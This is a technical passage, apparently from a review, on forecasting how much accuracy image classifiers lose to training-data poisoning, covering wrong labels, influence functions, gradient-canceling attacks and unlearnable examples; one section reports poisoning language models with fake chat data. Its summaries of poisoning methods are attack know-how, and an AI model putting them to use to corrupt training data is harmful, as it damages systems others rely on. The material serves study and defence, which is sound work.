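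This does not fully account for their 85%. With one correct and ten random labels per image, the true label is the most common for only about a quarter of the images, if ties are broken at random. The network must also have pooled labels across different pictures of the same class. Rolnick and colleagues found further evidence against repetition as the main cause. On MNIST, with 2,500 clean images, accuracy was essentially the same whether the noisy labels were on repeated images or new ones.

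In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, larger networks lost less accuracy than smaller ones. With 100 random labels per clean one, a single-layer network fell to 40% accuracy on MNIST, while the convolutional network stayed at 91%. On CIFAR-10, the deep ResNet lost accuracy more slowly than smaller convolutional networks. A larger network can memorise more, but it may also be better at recognising what images of one class have in common.

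**Training methods designed for wrong labels** can keep a network from memorising even in a long run. Chen and colleagues based theirs on the memorising formula. They train a network on half the data and keep only those images in the other half whose labels match its predictions. A correct label survives this filter with probability 1 − η. A wrong one survives only if the network happens to make the same mistake, so under uniform flips the share of correct labels among the survivors is

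(1 − η)² / [(1 − η)² + η²/(c − 1)].

With η = 50% and ten classes, the formula gives 90% correct labels after filtering, up from 50% before, and the CIFAR-10 results followed it closely. The researchers then repeated the selection to recover more of the correct labels and trained a 32-layer ResNet mainly on the selected data. Its clean accuracy was 84.8% at a uniform flip rate of 50%, where the memorising rule gives 50%, and 52.3% at a flip rate of 80%, where the rule gives 20%. With 40% of labels flipped to one fixed class, its clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 60% under the rule.

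## Predicting the effect of a small amount of poison

The rules for wrong labels assume random errors. When the poison share λ is small, an estimate based on calculus also covers other kinds of poison, because a slight change to the training loss should change the trained weights only slightly. Under this estimate, the excess risk (the rise in average loss on clean data) is proportional to λ², so halving the poison cuts the excess risk to a quarter. Convolutional networks often don't meet the estimate's conditions, and the excess risk can then follow a different power of λ.

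### The square law

Let θ stand for all the weights of the network, L_clean for the average loss on clean examples and L_poison for the average loss on the poison. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − λ)L_clean(θ) + λL_poison(θ).

Suppose that training on clean data alone ends at the weights θ₀, where L_clean is lowest. The gradient of L_clean is zero there. The gradient of the mixture at θ₀ is λg, where

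g = (gradient of L_poison at θ₀) − (gradient of L_clean at θ₀).

The weights therefore move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the clean loss, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the weights change. For a single weight, the curvature is the second derivative. For many weights it is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, with one row and one column per weight. A small move Δθ changes the gradient by about HΔθ, so the new minimum is where λg + HΔθ = 0, which gives

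Δθ ≈ −λH⁻¹g.

Multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the curvature in each direction, so the same pull moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flatter.

The remaining step is to convert this move into damage. Let R be the evaluation risk, meaning the average loss on clean test data, and let G be its Hessian. Near θ₀,

R(θ₀ + Δθ) − R(θ₀) ≈ (gradient of R at θ₀) · Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀGΔθ.

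Since Δθ is proportional to λ, the first term on the right is proportional to λ and the second to λ². But if θ₀ also minimises the evaluation risk, the gradient of R is zero there and the linear term vanishes. The bottom of a valley is level, so a short step away from it gains almost no height. Substituting the formula for Δθ leaves

excess risk ≈ (λ²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

For example, suppose the model has one weight, θ. Let L_clean = θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and L_poison = (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The gradient of the mixture is (1 − λ)θ + λ(θ − 1) = θ − λ, so training ends at θ = λ and the excess risk is λ²/2. This is 0.005 with 10% poison and 0.00005 with 1%. The general formula gives the same answer with H = G = 1 and g = −1.

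What counts as a small amount of poison depends on the curvature. Suppose the clean loss is a hundred times flatter, L_clean = 0.01θ²/2, and the poison is as before. The formula now predicts a move of 100λ and an excess risk of 50λ², a hundred times the earlier figure. At λ = 1% the predicted weight is 1, but the exact minimum is at 0.50 and the true excess risk is a quarter of the prediction. The error arises because the formula leaves out the poison's own curvature, and 1% of that curvature is about as large as the curvature of the clean loss. The formula is accurate here only if λ is far below 1%.

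The coefficient of λ² depends on g, and therefore on the choice of poison. An attacker who computes the poison can make the coefficient larger by aiming at flat directions. Measured losses from such poison do not follow the square law. The formula also assumes unlimited training data, so it omits the harm from having fewer clean images when poison replaces some of them.

### Damage that follows other powers

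*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves the square law and states its conditions. Both losses must be analytic near θ₀, meaning that a power series reproduces them exactly. The clean loss must curve upwards in every direction, and the evaluation risk must have a minimum at θ₀. The excess risk is then a series in whole powers of λ that in general starts with λ², so no model that meets these conditions, however complicated, can produce damage proportional to λ^1.5.

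They had reason to ask, because their own experiments gave fractional powers. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text and inserted poisoned passages while keeping all the clean ones. The poison imitated chat exchanges in which the reply was either random characters or French text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same design for the same number of steps and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word or word fragment, so a small relative rise in perplexity is nearly equal to the rise in loss. The rise was roughly proportional to a fractional power of λ. This power changed during training, and in the runs with random characters, it was higher in larger models by the end of the planned runs.

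The power matters a great deal when extrapolating from the damage measured at a convenient poison share to the damage at a lower one. Suppose 10% poison raises the average loss by 0.1.

| Power of λ | Predicted rise in loss at 1% poison |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |

Halder and colleagues attribute fractional powers to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In such data the chance that a quantity exceeds u falls only as u^−q, so a smaller q means more extremes. Suppose the learner clips every value above a threshold τ, and the poison is as large as the threshold allows. Clipping discards real information, which causes an error proportional to τ^−(q−1), and the poison causes an error proportional to λτ. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. The best threshold is proportional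 to λ^(−1/q), which makes both errors proportional to λ^(1−1/q). The excess risk is proportional to the square of the error, and therefore to λ^(2−2/q), so the power is 1.5 for q = 4. This does not contradict the theorem, because the best threshold grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the training problem no longer changes smoothly with λ.

This calculation assumes plenty of data for every weight. Halder and colleagues dropped that assumption in a regression model with P weights and D examples, where each example carries information about only one weight. If the ratio P/D stays fixed while λ shrinks, each weight has only a few examples. Most weights receive no poisoned examples, but a weight that does receive one has too little clean data to outweigh it, and its squared error is of order τ². The number of weights affected is proportional to λ, so the poison adds λτ² to the risk, rather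 than (λτ)². Clipping adds a term proportional to τ^−q, and choosing τ to minimize the total gives an excess risk proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)).

For q = 2, the power is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data, and for q = 4 it is 1.5 and 0.67. The power therefore depends on the order of the limits, meaning whether the data per weight become unlimited before or after the poison share goes to zero. Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. For q = 2, the fitted power fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of weights per example rose.

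The link from this model to the language models is more tentative. Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts as the threshold, because gradient descent learns steep directions quickly and has barely begun to learn the flattest ones when training stops. In a model with 168 million weights, they found signs that very flat directions are common enough to make the distribution heavy-tailed. However, the predicted power appears only if the training time matches a value that depends on λ. They assume this match and say that experiments have yet to confirm several of their other assumptions.

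None of these runs used a convolutional network or images, so the powers measured in language models do not carry over to image classifiers. The theorem still applies because it does not assume a particular network design. If the damage to an image classifier follows a fractional power as λ shrinks, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. The scarce-data result is at least a reason for caution with image classifiers, because an 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The regression model also suggests that the power may change at very low poison shares, so a line fitted between 5% and 20% poison may be wrong at 0.1%.

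### Influence functions: the effect of one example

The same expansion is much older in statistics, where it estimates how a fitted model would change if one example had more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to neural networks. If the poison is a single example z added to n clean ones, then λ is about 1/n and g is the gradient of the loss on z. The weights move by about −(1/n)H⁻¹g, and the loss on a particular test image changes by

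−(1/n) (gradient of the loss on the test image)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z).

Without the factor 1/n, this quantity is the influence of z on the test image. Reversing the sign gives an estimate of the effect of removing z.

The effect on a single test image is linear in the amount of poison, because the clean optimum minimises the average loss and the gradient for an individual image is usually not zero. A little poison makes the network slightly worse on some images and slightly better on others, and these linear effects cancel in the average. Individual images can therefore be vulnerable even when average performance is not. Koh and Liang took a large network that distinguished dogs from fish, retrained only its last layer, and made imperceptible changes to one of its 1,800 training images. Attacking each test image separately, they reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591 that the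 network had classified correctly.

For an ordinary network, H is too large to store, since a million weights give it a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead computed only the product of H with a given list of numbers, and approximated the inverse from many such products. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They checked the predictions by removing one training image at a time and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST, where the loss has a single minimum.

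They also tested a tiny convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images. Training had not fully converged, and the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added 0.01 to the curvature in every direction (damping). For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 means an exact straight-line relationship. Koh and Liang left open how to predict the effect of larger changes, such as removing a whole group of examples.

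### Do influence functions work in deep networks?

Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the test on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, then removed the 40 most influential training images in turn. After each removal, they continued training from the existing weights. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the formula puts all 40 images in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. They trained all these networks with weight decay. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, and VGG13 has 13 layers and no residual connections.

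| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure is based on only 40 images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little, but the drop from the smallest network to the largest is too big to be chance. On ImageNet, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. Weight decay helped in some cases. In a small network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without, but VGG13 did better on CIFAR-10 without it.

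The test may explain part of the failure. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of one training image among 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of images to get a clearer signal.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) pursued this objection in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found that depth and width had no significant effect on the quality of the predictions. Basu and colleagues had reported an effect, but no significance tests. Epifano and colleagues also saw the loss jump while they retrained a network on MNIST, which suggests that the network had moved to a different minimum. The formula describes movement within one minimum, so comparing its predictions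 with such a run is not a fair test. Even so, Epifano and colleagues confirmed the poor results for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In two of the networks tested, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.85, but the predicted changes matched the actual ones in size in only one of them. A formula can therefore rank training images correctly and still get the size of their effects badly wrong, which is a problem for forecasting accuracy loss because the forecast depends on that size.

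Another reply is that the formula approximates the response to a different training problem. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows this for a damped version with a simplified curvature that is never negative. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this problem starts from the current network, even if training has not converged. It raises or lowers the loss on one example and penalises any change in the weights or in the network's outputs on the training data. The answer is well defined for a deep network and may show which examples shaped its behaviour. But a poisoned network usually trains on the poison from the beginning, so there is no clean network to start from and no penalty for moving away from one. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the method to groups of examples and also tests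 its estimates against the penalised problem, not against retraining on the changed data. Success on that test is therefore not evidence that the formula can predict how much accuracy a network loses to poisoning.

### What else breaks the approximation in a convolutional network

**Early stopping** brings back the linear term because the weights have not reached the minimum when training ends. In the one-weight example, suppose training starts at θ = 1 and stops after covering 90% of the distance to its minimum. The clean run ends at 0.1 and the poisoned run at 0.1 + 0.9λ, so poisoning raises the loss by 0.09λ + 0.405λ². For 1% poison this is about 0.0009, or 19 times the increase after complete training. If training starts at −1 instead, the linear term is negative and 1% poison slightly improves the network, because it moves the weight towards the clean minimum faster.

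Halder and colleagues include such linear terms in their account of language models. They expect the damage to be proportional to λ early in training, and the exponent of λ later to fall below 1 in small models and rise above 1 in large ones. Early stopping makes the square law unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the damage large, and it can still protect well, as it did against wrong labels.

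**Many optima** make the answer ambiguous. A large network can reach almost the same training loss with very different weights, depending on its random start and the order of images. The formula follows only the minimum nearest to θ₀. The weights may also be able to move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the original formula as undefined for modern networks.

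Damping makes it computable again, but the result depends on the damping value. In a perfectly flat direction, a damping value of 0.001 gives a predicted move ten times as large as a value of 0.01.

The square law can fail even for simple label errors if no finite weights minimize the loss. For a photograph that is certainly a cat, the loss −log p keeps falling as the network's probability p for "cat" approaches 1, which no finite weights reach. If a share λ of such photographs carry wrong labels, a network that averages them gives "cat" a probability of 1 − λ. Its loss on a clean cat is then −log(1 − λ), which for small λ is about λ rather than a multiple of λ². The square law does hold for ambiguous pictures. If a picture is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, and a share λ of the labels are swapped, the excess loss is about λ²/12. Most photographs in the standard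 datasets are clear, so the linear rule is more relevant to them.

A network that memorises its training labels departs from the law in a different way. Its accuracy loss is proportional to the flip rate, so cutting the number of wrong labels to a tenth cuts the loss to a tenth, rather than to the hundredth that the law predicts. This is because each wrong label it memorises makes it misclassify similar images, however rare wrong labels are in the rest of the data. Likewise, when data are scarce, the damage that poison does to the regression model at a fixed threshold is proportional to λ.

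Kinks in the loss violate the formula's smoothness condition. Most convolutional networks set negative sums to zero, so their response to a weight can change slope abruptly. Koh and Liang tested a simpler classifier whose loss has such a kink and found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation only, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining. Their small convolutional network used a smooth function instead of setting negative sums to zero, so its good result does not show that the formula works for the usual design.

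Accuracy changes in steps because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The loss changes smoothly with the true class's probability, so poison can raise it without changing any answers. With 20% uniform label errors, a network that averages the labels assigns the true class of a clear image a probability of 80%, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.22 but leaves accuracy at 100%.

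To convert a predicted change in scores into a drop in accuracy, we need to know how many images are close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose that in a test set of 10,000, the true class leads by less than 0.1 for 40 images, with the leads spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Poison that reduces every lead by 0.1 lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and half that reduction lowers it by 0.2. The drop in accuracy is proportional to the shift in scores, and so to λ, even if the average loss follows the square law. The cancellation that removes the linear term from the average loss need not occur for accuracy, because training minimises the loss and not the number of mistakes.

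## How much crafted poison is needed for a given loss

In 2023 Lu and colleagues derived a formula for the minimum ratio of crafted poison to clean examples needed to produce a particular set of damaged weights. But accuracy starts to fall at much smaller ratios, so the formula cannot be used to work out how much poison is harmless. For now, forecasts of the loss have to be based on measured curves of accuracy against poison ratio, which depend heavily on the attack and on whether the poisoned images must have valid pixel values.

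### Early attacks on convolutional networks

Crafting poison is a two-level problem, since judging each candidate takes a whole training run. Early attacks on simple classifiers avoided that run by assuming that training ends where the gradient is zero. This assumption makes it possible to calculate how the trained weights shift when a poisoned example changes, much as influence functions do. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights, as Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) note in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, so the method is infeasible for large networks.

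Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, made the attack feasible for a convolutional network by simulating a shortened training run and tracing its steps backwards. Adding ten crafted images to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 raised the error rate of logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, from 2% to 4.3%. The error rate of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights rose only slightly. Poison computed against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

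Müller and colleagues later ran the same attack with 10% poison on training sets of 100 or 300 images. In three of four tasks, the convolutional network ended up more accurate than a small fully connected one. In telling 1s from 7s, for example, the convolutional network was 95% accurate and the fully connected one 86%. In the fourth task, with the digits 1, 5 and 6, the convolutional network did slightly worse, at 86% against 88%.

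Small training sets also make these attacks look stronger than they are. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that two older attacks, including the back-gradient attack, weakened as the training set grew, with the poison ratio held at 3%. On the full MNIST dataset, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours to compute and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Their own attack, which generates all the poison at once with a separate network, lowered it by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, their attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from a clean accuracy of 94.95%.

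Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an early result that looks far more alarming. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, they cut LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to about 21% by updating an already trained network on poisoned data, and they measured accuracy right after these updates. Training from scratch on a mixture of clean and poisoned images is a different test, because the clean images keep counteracting the poison's effect on the weights. Yang and colleagues expected regular retraining to reduce the effect.

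### When can poison produce a chosen set of weights?

Weights that reduce a network's accuracy are easy to find by editing the network directly. In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues compared such edits with their earlier poisoning attack. The poison had changed the weights of the MNIST network by 74%, relative to their original size, and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Direct edits of at most 50% lowered it by more than 20 points. They therefore asked whether poison could make training produce weights like the edited ones, which they call target parameters.

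Let w be the target parameters, g the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and g_p the average gradient of the poison there. Training can settle at w only if the gradient of the whole training set is zero at that point, which makes w a stationary point. In terms of the poison ratio ρ, this means

g + ρg_p = 0.

To hold the weights at w, the poisoned examples must pull toward w as hard as the clean examples pull away from it. If there is a limit to how hard each poisoned example can pull, a minimum number of them is needed.

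Logistic regression with two classes has such a limit. Let x be the list of an image's pixel values and let its label y be +1 or −1. The expression ⟨w, x⟩ means that we multiply each weight by its pixel value and add up the products. The score for the labelled class is t = y⟨w, x⟩, the loss is log(1 + e^−t), and the gradient of the loss is −yx/(1 + e^t). Multiplying this gradient by w in the same way gives

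⟨w, gradient⟩ = −t/(1 + e^t).

When this number is negative, the example pulls the weights outwards, towards larger values. The outward pull is weak if t is near zero. It is also weak if t is large, because the classifier then gives the label a probability near 100% and has little left to learn from the example. The pull is strongest at t ≈ 1.28, where the target weights give the label a probability of 78%. Its value there is 0.28, which is the maximum for any image, however extreme its pixels.

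Multiplying the condition g + ρg_p = 0 by w gives ⟨w, g⟩ = −ρ⟨w, g_p⟩, and the right-hand side is at most 0.28ρ. The poison ratio must therefore be at least

τ = max(⟨w, g⟩/0.28, 0).

This is the reachability threshold. It is zero if the clean data do not pull the weights inwards, and then any amount of poison is enough. Lu and colleagues also prove that if the attacker can use any pixel values, then above τ some set of poison makes w a stationary point. For logistic regression, w then also minimises the training loss. Restrictions on the images can only make the target harder to reach, so τ remains a lower bound on the poison needed.

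Two sets of weights can have the same accuracy but very different thresholds, as a three-point example from the paper shows. The clean points lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with the labels plus, minus and plus. The best logistic model gives "plus" a probability of 2/3 at every point. Doubling its weights raises the probability to 4/5 but changes none of its predictions. For the doubled weights, ⟨w, g⟩ = 2 ln 2 × (4/5 − 2/3) ≈ 0.185 and τ ≈ 0.66, so an attacker needs about two poisoned examples for every three clean ones to produce them. The original weights need no poison.

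Regression with squared error has no threshold. The label y is a number, the loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², and the gradient is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. An example's gradient grows in proportion to its error, without limit, so one example with an extreme enough label can cancel any clean gradient. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, the regression always ended at the target, and the poisoned points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

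### More classes and more layers

With more than two classes, one example can pull harder. For c classes, the strongest outward pull is the number b that solves b·e^b = (c − 1)/e, and the threshold becomes

τ(c) = max(⟨w, g⟩/b, 0).

The value of b is 0.28 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200. The ten-class threshold is therefore about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives for the same weights and gradient. The formula for many classes gives only a necessary condition, because it constrains a single sum, while the poison has to cancel every entry of the gradient.

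The condition is even weaker for a neural network. The formula uses only the last layer's weights and their gradient, but the poison must also cancel the gradients in all the earlier layers. A deep network's loss can also have many stationary points, so training may end at a different one even if the target is among them. Training therefore cannot reach the target exactly if the poison ratio is below τ(c), and it may still miss the target if the ratio is above τ(c).

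### Measured losses

Lu and colleagues took target weights from an existing method of editing trained networks. In an attack they call Gradient Canceling, they computed poison whose gradient comes as close as possible to canceling the clean gradient at those weights. Each poisoned image kept the label of the clean image it started from. They trained each network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together, and the table gives its accuracy loss in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The thresholds come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice.

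| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Loss at the target weights | Two-class τ | Loss at ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
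| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

These losses are much larger than those from the 2022 attack, which reduced the small convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11, 1.31 and 4.76 points at the same three ratios. The 2022 attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54, 6.28 and 17.21 points, so the two attacks caused nearly the same loss in that network when there was one poisoned image per clean one. Losses in the older literature were therefore low because the attacks were weak as well as because the networks were robust.

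Replacing clean images with poison lowered accuracy about as much as adding poison to the full clean set. At ρ = 0.03, the small convolutional network lost 9.62 points when the poison replaced randomly chosen clean images and 9.55 when it was added. Lu and colleagues expect a larger gap if the attacker removes the most useful clean images.

### The loss comes before the threshold

The convolutional network on MNIST lost accuracy even at poisoning ratios below the threshold τ. Its target weights have τ = 0.98 by the two-class formula and about 0.25 by the ten-class formula, so no poison at ρ = 0.1 can make training settle exactly at the target. At that ratio the network still lost 20.10 points, about four fifths of the 24.78 it would lose with the target weights. At ρ = 0.03 it lost 9.55 points.

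This is because accuracy depends on the network's predictions, and many different weights give much the same predictions. Lu and colleagues halved the target weights of the MNIST classifiers, which made the targets less confident without changing their accuracy. For the convolutional network, τ fell from 0.98 to 0.42 and the accuracy loss at ρ = 0.03 rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points. For logistic regression, the loss at that ratio nearly doubled, from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

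In two-class logistic regression, scaling the target weights towards zero leaves the model's predictions unchanged while τ also approaches zero. If pixel values are unlimited, there is therefore no minimum amount of poison for a given accuracy loss, only for a given set of weights. However, as the number of poisoned images falls, their pixel values may have to grow roughly in proportion to 1/ρ, which real image files do not allow.

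The two-class threshold is not a strict minimum when there are ten classes. Lu and colleagues computed it for the weights that their 2022 attack had produced in logistic regression on MNIST and got 2.33, but the attack had used a ratio of only 1. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59 for the same weights, which is consistent with the ratio the attack used.

The two-class value is more useful for estimating the ratio ρ at which poisoning causes nearly all the accuracy loss that a particular target would produce. When Lu and colleagues set ρ equal to τ, all five networks in the table suffered between 92% and 98% of the loss that their target weights would cause. At ρ = 1, the fully connected network, which had by far the highest threshold, suffered only 60% of that loss, while the others suffered between 81% and 96%. In a toy problem with two weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once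 the ratio reached τ, as the theory predicts for a fixed target.

### The shape of the loss curve

Lu and colleagues also report a result on MNIST for a smaller amount of poison, ρ = 0.008. With the earlier figures, this makes four points on the curve for the small convolutional network.

| Poison ratio ρ | Poison share λ | Accuracy loss | Points lost per percentage point of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
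| 0.008 | 0.8% | 2.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 9.55 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 20.10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 23.80 | 0.5 |

The slope between two points on a log-log plot is the power of ρ that the accuracy loss follows between them. From 0.008 to 0.03 the slope is 0.94, so the accuracy loss is almost proportional to the amount of poison. From 0.03 to 0.1 it is ln(20.10/9.55)/ln(0.1/0.03), or about 0.62. From 0.1 to 1 it is 0.07, so ten times as much poison increases the accuracy loss by less than a fifth. None of these slopes is near 2, the exponent in the square law, which applies to the average loss and not to accuracy.

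The curve flattens because the attack steers retraining toward a fixed set of target weights, which lower accuracy by 24.78 points. Once the retrained network gives nearly the same outputs as the target, more poison can only bring it closer to that loss. This ceiling comes from the attacker's choice of target, not from the network. Editing the same network's weights directly, by up to 100%, lowers its accuracy by 86.15 points, although such targets also have higher thresholds. An assessor therefore can't assume that a plateau in a measured curve is the worst possible loss.

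It would be convenient if one measurement were enough to draw the whole curve. A natural candidate is

loss = L(1 − e^(−ρ/k)),

where L is the loss at the target weights and k is a constant fitted to the result at ρ = 0.03. For the small convolutional network, this gives 3.0 points at ρ = 0.008 and 19.9 at ρ = 0.1, close to the measured 2.77 and 20.10. The same method fails for ResNet-18, where it predicts 20.9 points at ρ = 0.1 and the measured loss is 16.40. The residual networks lose more than half of the target's damage by ρ = 0.03 and then approach the rest slowly. Their slopes from 0.03 to 0.1 are about 0.15 and 0.16.

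The curve for the 2022 attack has the opposite shape. On the small convolutional network, its slope is 0.14 between ρ = 0.03 and 0.1 and 0.56 between 0.1 and 1, so most of the damage occurs above ρ = 0.1. The network and dataset are the same, so the shape also depends on the attack, and a curve measured with one attack does not reliably predict the curve for another.

### Valid pixel values

Most of the losses reported for Gradient Canceling come from images that an ordinary image file could not store, because the attack could push pixel values outside the normal range. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with pixel values clipped to the range of the clean images. The table compares the results for the small convolutional network, with and without Sever, a filter that removes the training examples whose gradients stand out most.

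| Poison from Gradient Canceling | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel values | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| Any pixel values, after filtering | 5.55 | 16.55 | 21.05 |
| Pixel values in range | 5.87 | 12.50 | 13.32 |
| Pixel values in range, after filtering | 4.36 | 11.32 | 12.51 |

Clipping removed about two fifths of the loss. It also made the poison harder to filter out, since the remaining images stood out less. Two other defences did little in either case.

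Restricting the poison to valid pixel values seems to matter far more on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tested Gradient Canceling under this restriction, replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training images (λ = 2.5%). Accuracy fell by less than 1 point, while Lu and colleagues had measured a loss of 13.73 points on the same dataset at a similar poison share. The 2025 paper attributes the gap to the pixel range. The pixel range probably explains much of it, but clipping had a much milder effect on MNIST, and the two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and training schedules.

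The same paper describes a much stronger attack that also keeps pixel values valid. It calculates how each poisoned pixel affects the loss on clean validation images through the entire training run, then adjusts the images and their labels to raise that loss, without using target weights. With the same 1,000 images, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, a loss of nearly six points per percentage point of poison, compared with about one point for a network that memorises random wrong labels.

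That figure applies to a network whose design the researchers had modified so that its trained weights respond smoothly to changes in the data. When they trained a standard version with the same poison, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This loss of 10.2 points is more relevant to an assessor, because an attacker cannot usually choose the victim's design, and it is still more than ten times the loss from Gradient Canceling under the same restriction. The failure of one attack with valid pixels therefore did not show that the network was safe.

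### What the attacker can see

All these attacks require considerable knowledge. Gradient Canceling needs the clean training data and the network's architecture, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. In their 2022 paper, they tested poison computed against a substitute model. On MNIST at ρ = 0.03, poison made for the convolutional network lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points, compared with 0.62 for poison made for a fully connected network and 0.27 for poison made for logistic regression. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points, nearly as much as the 1.50 from poison made for the fully connected network itself. An attacker who does not know the architecture may therefore lose little by preparing for a convolutional network.

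The largest reported losses come from attackers who can intervene during training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes an attack that reduced image classifiers to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poison. The attacker sees the current weights at every training step and adds newly computed images to each batch. Someone who plants images in a dataset before training begins cannot do this, so the result does not belong on the same curve as the others. It is relevant to systems that keep learning from outside contributions while revealing their weights, such as some forms of distributed training.

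*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also computes poison by working backwards from harmful gradients. In its MNIST experiments, the accuracy loss remained substantial after five epochs, although the attacker did not control the order of the training images.

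## Predicting the loss when the images themselves are altered

An attacker can also leave every label correct and make small changes to the pixels of many or all training images. If every image is altered, a network that would have reached 95% accuracy can fall almost to random guessing. If some images are left unaltered, the network usually does about as well as if it had trained on those alone. In that case, an assessor can estimate the lost accuracy from a learning curve, which shows the accuracy reached with each number of clean training images.

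Researchers mostly propose altering images as protection. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, imagined people altering their photographs before posting them so that a company collecting them without permission could not train a good network on them. Here the "attacker" owns the pictures and the "victim" is the company, but the accuracy loss means the same thing.

### An easier cue than the object

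Suppose every cat picture contains one faint pattern and every dog picture another. The network can lower its training loss by recognising the patterns, without learning what cats and dogs look like. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Test images lack the patterns, so the trained network has little basis for classifying them. *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that shortcuts work on networks of different designs.

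A faint pattern can be easy to detect because its effect adds up across all the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a pattern raises or lowers each value by 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, a detector that adds the raised values and subtracts the lowered ones gets about 24,600 from the pattern. If the choice to raise or lower each value is random, the original picture typically contributes only about 7,500 in either direction, because most of its values cancel.

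Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, tested patterns of this kind. A linear classifier, which has a single layer of weights, got 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images right, compared with 46.5% of clean ones. They also proved that a linear classifier can fit all n altered images with a probability of at least

1 − nc(2e^(−dδ²/18) + e^(−d/32)),

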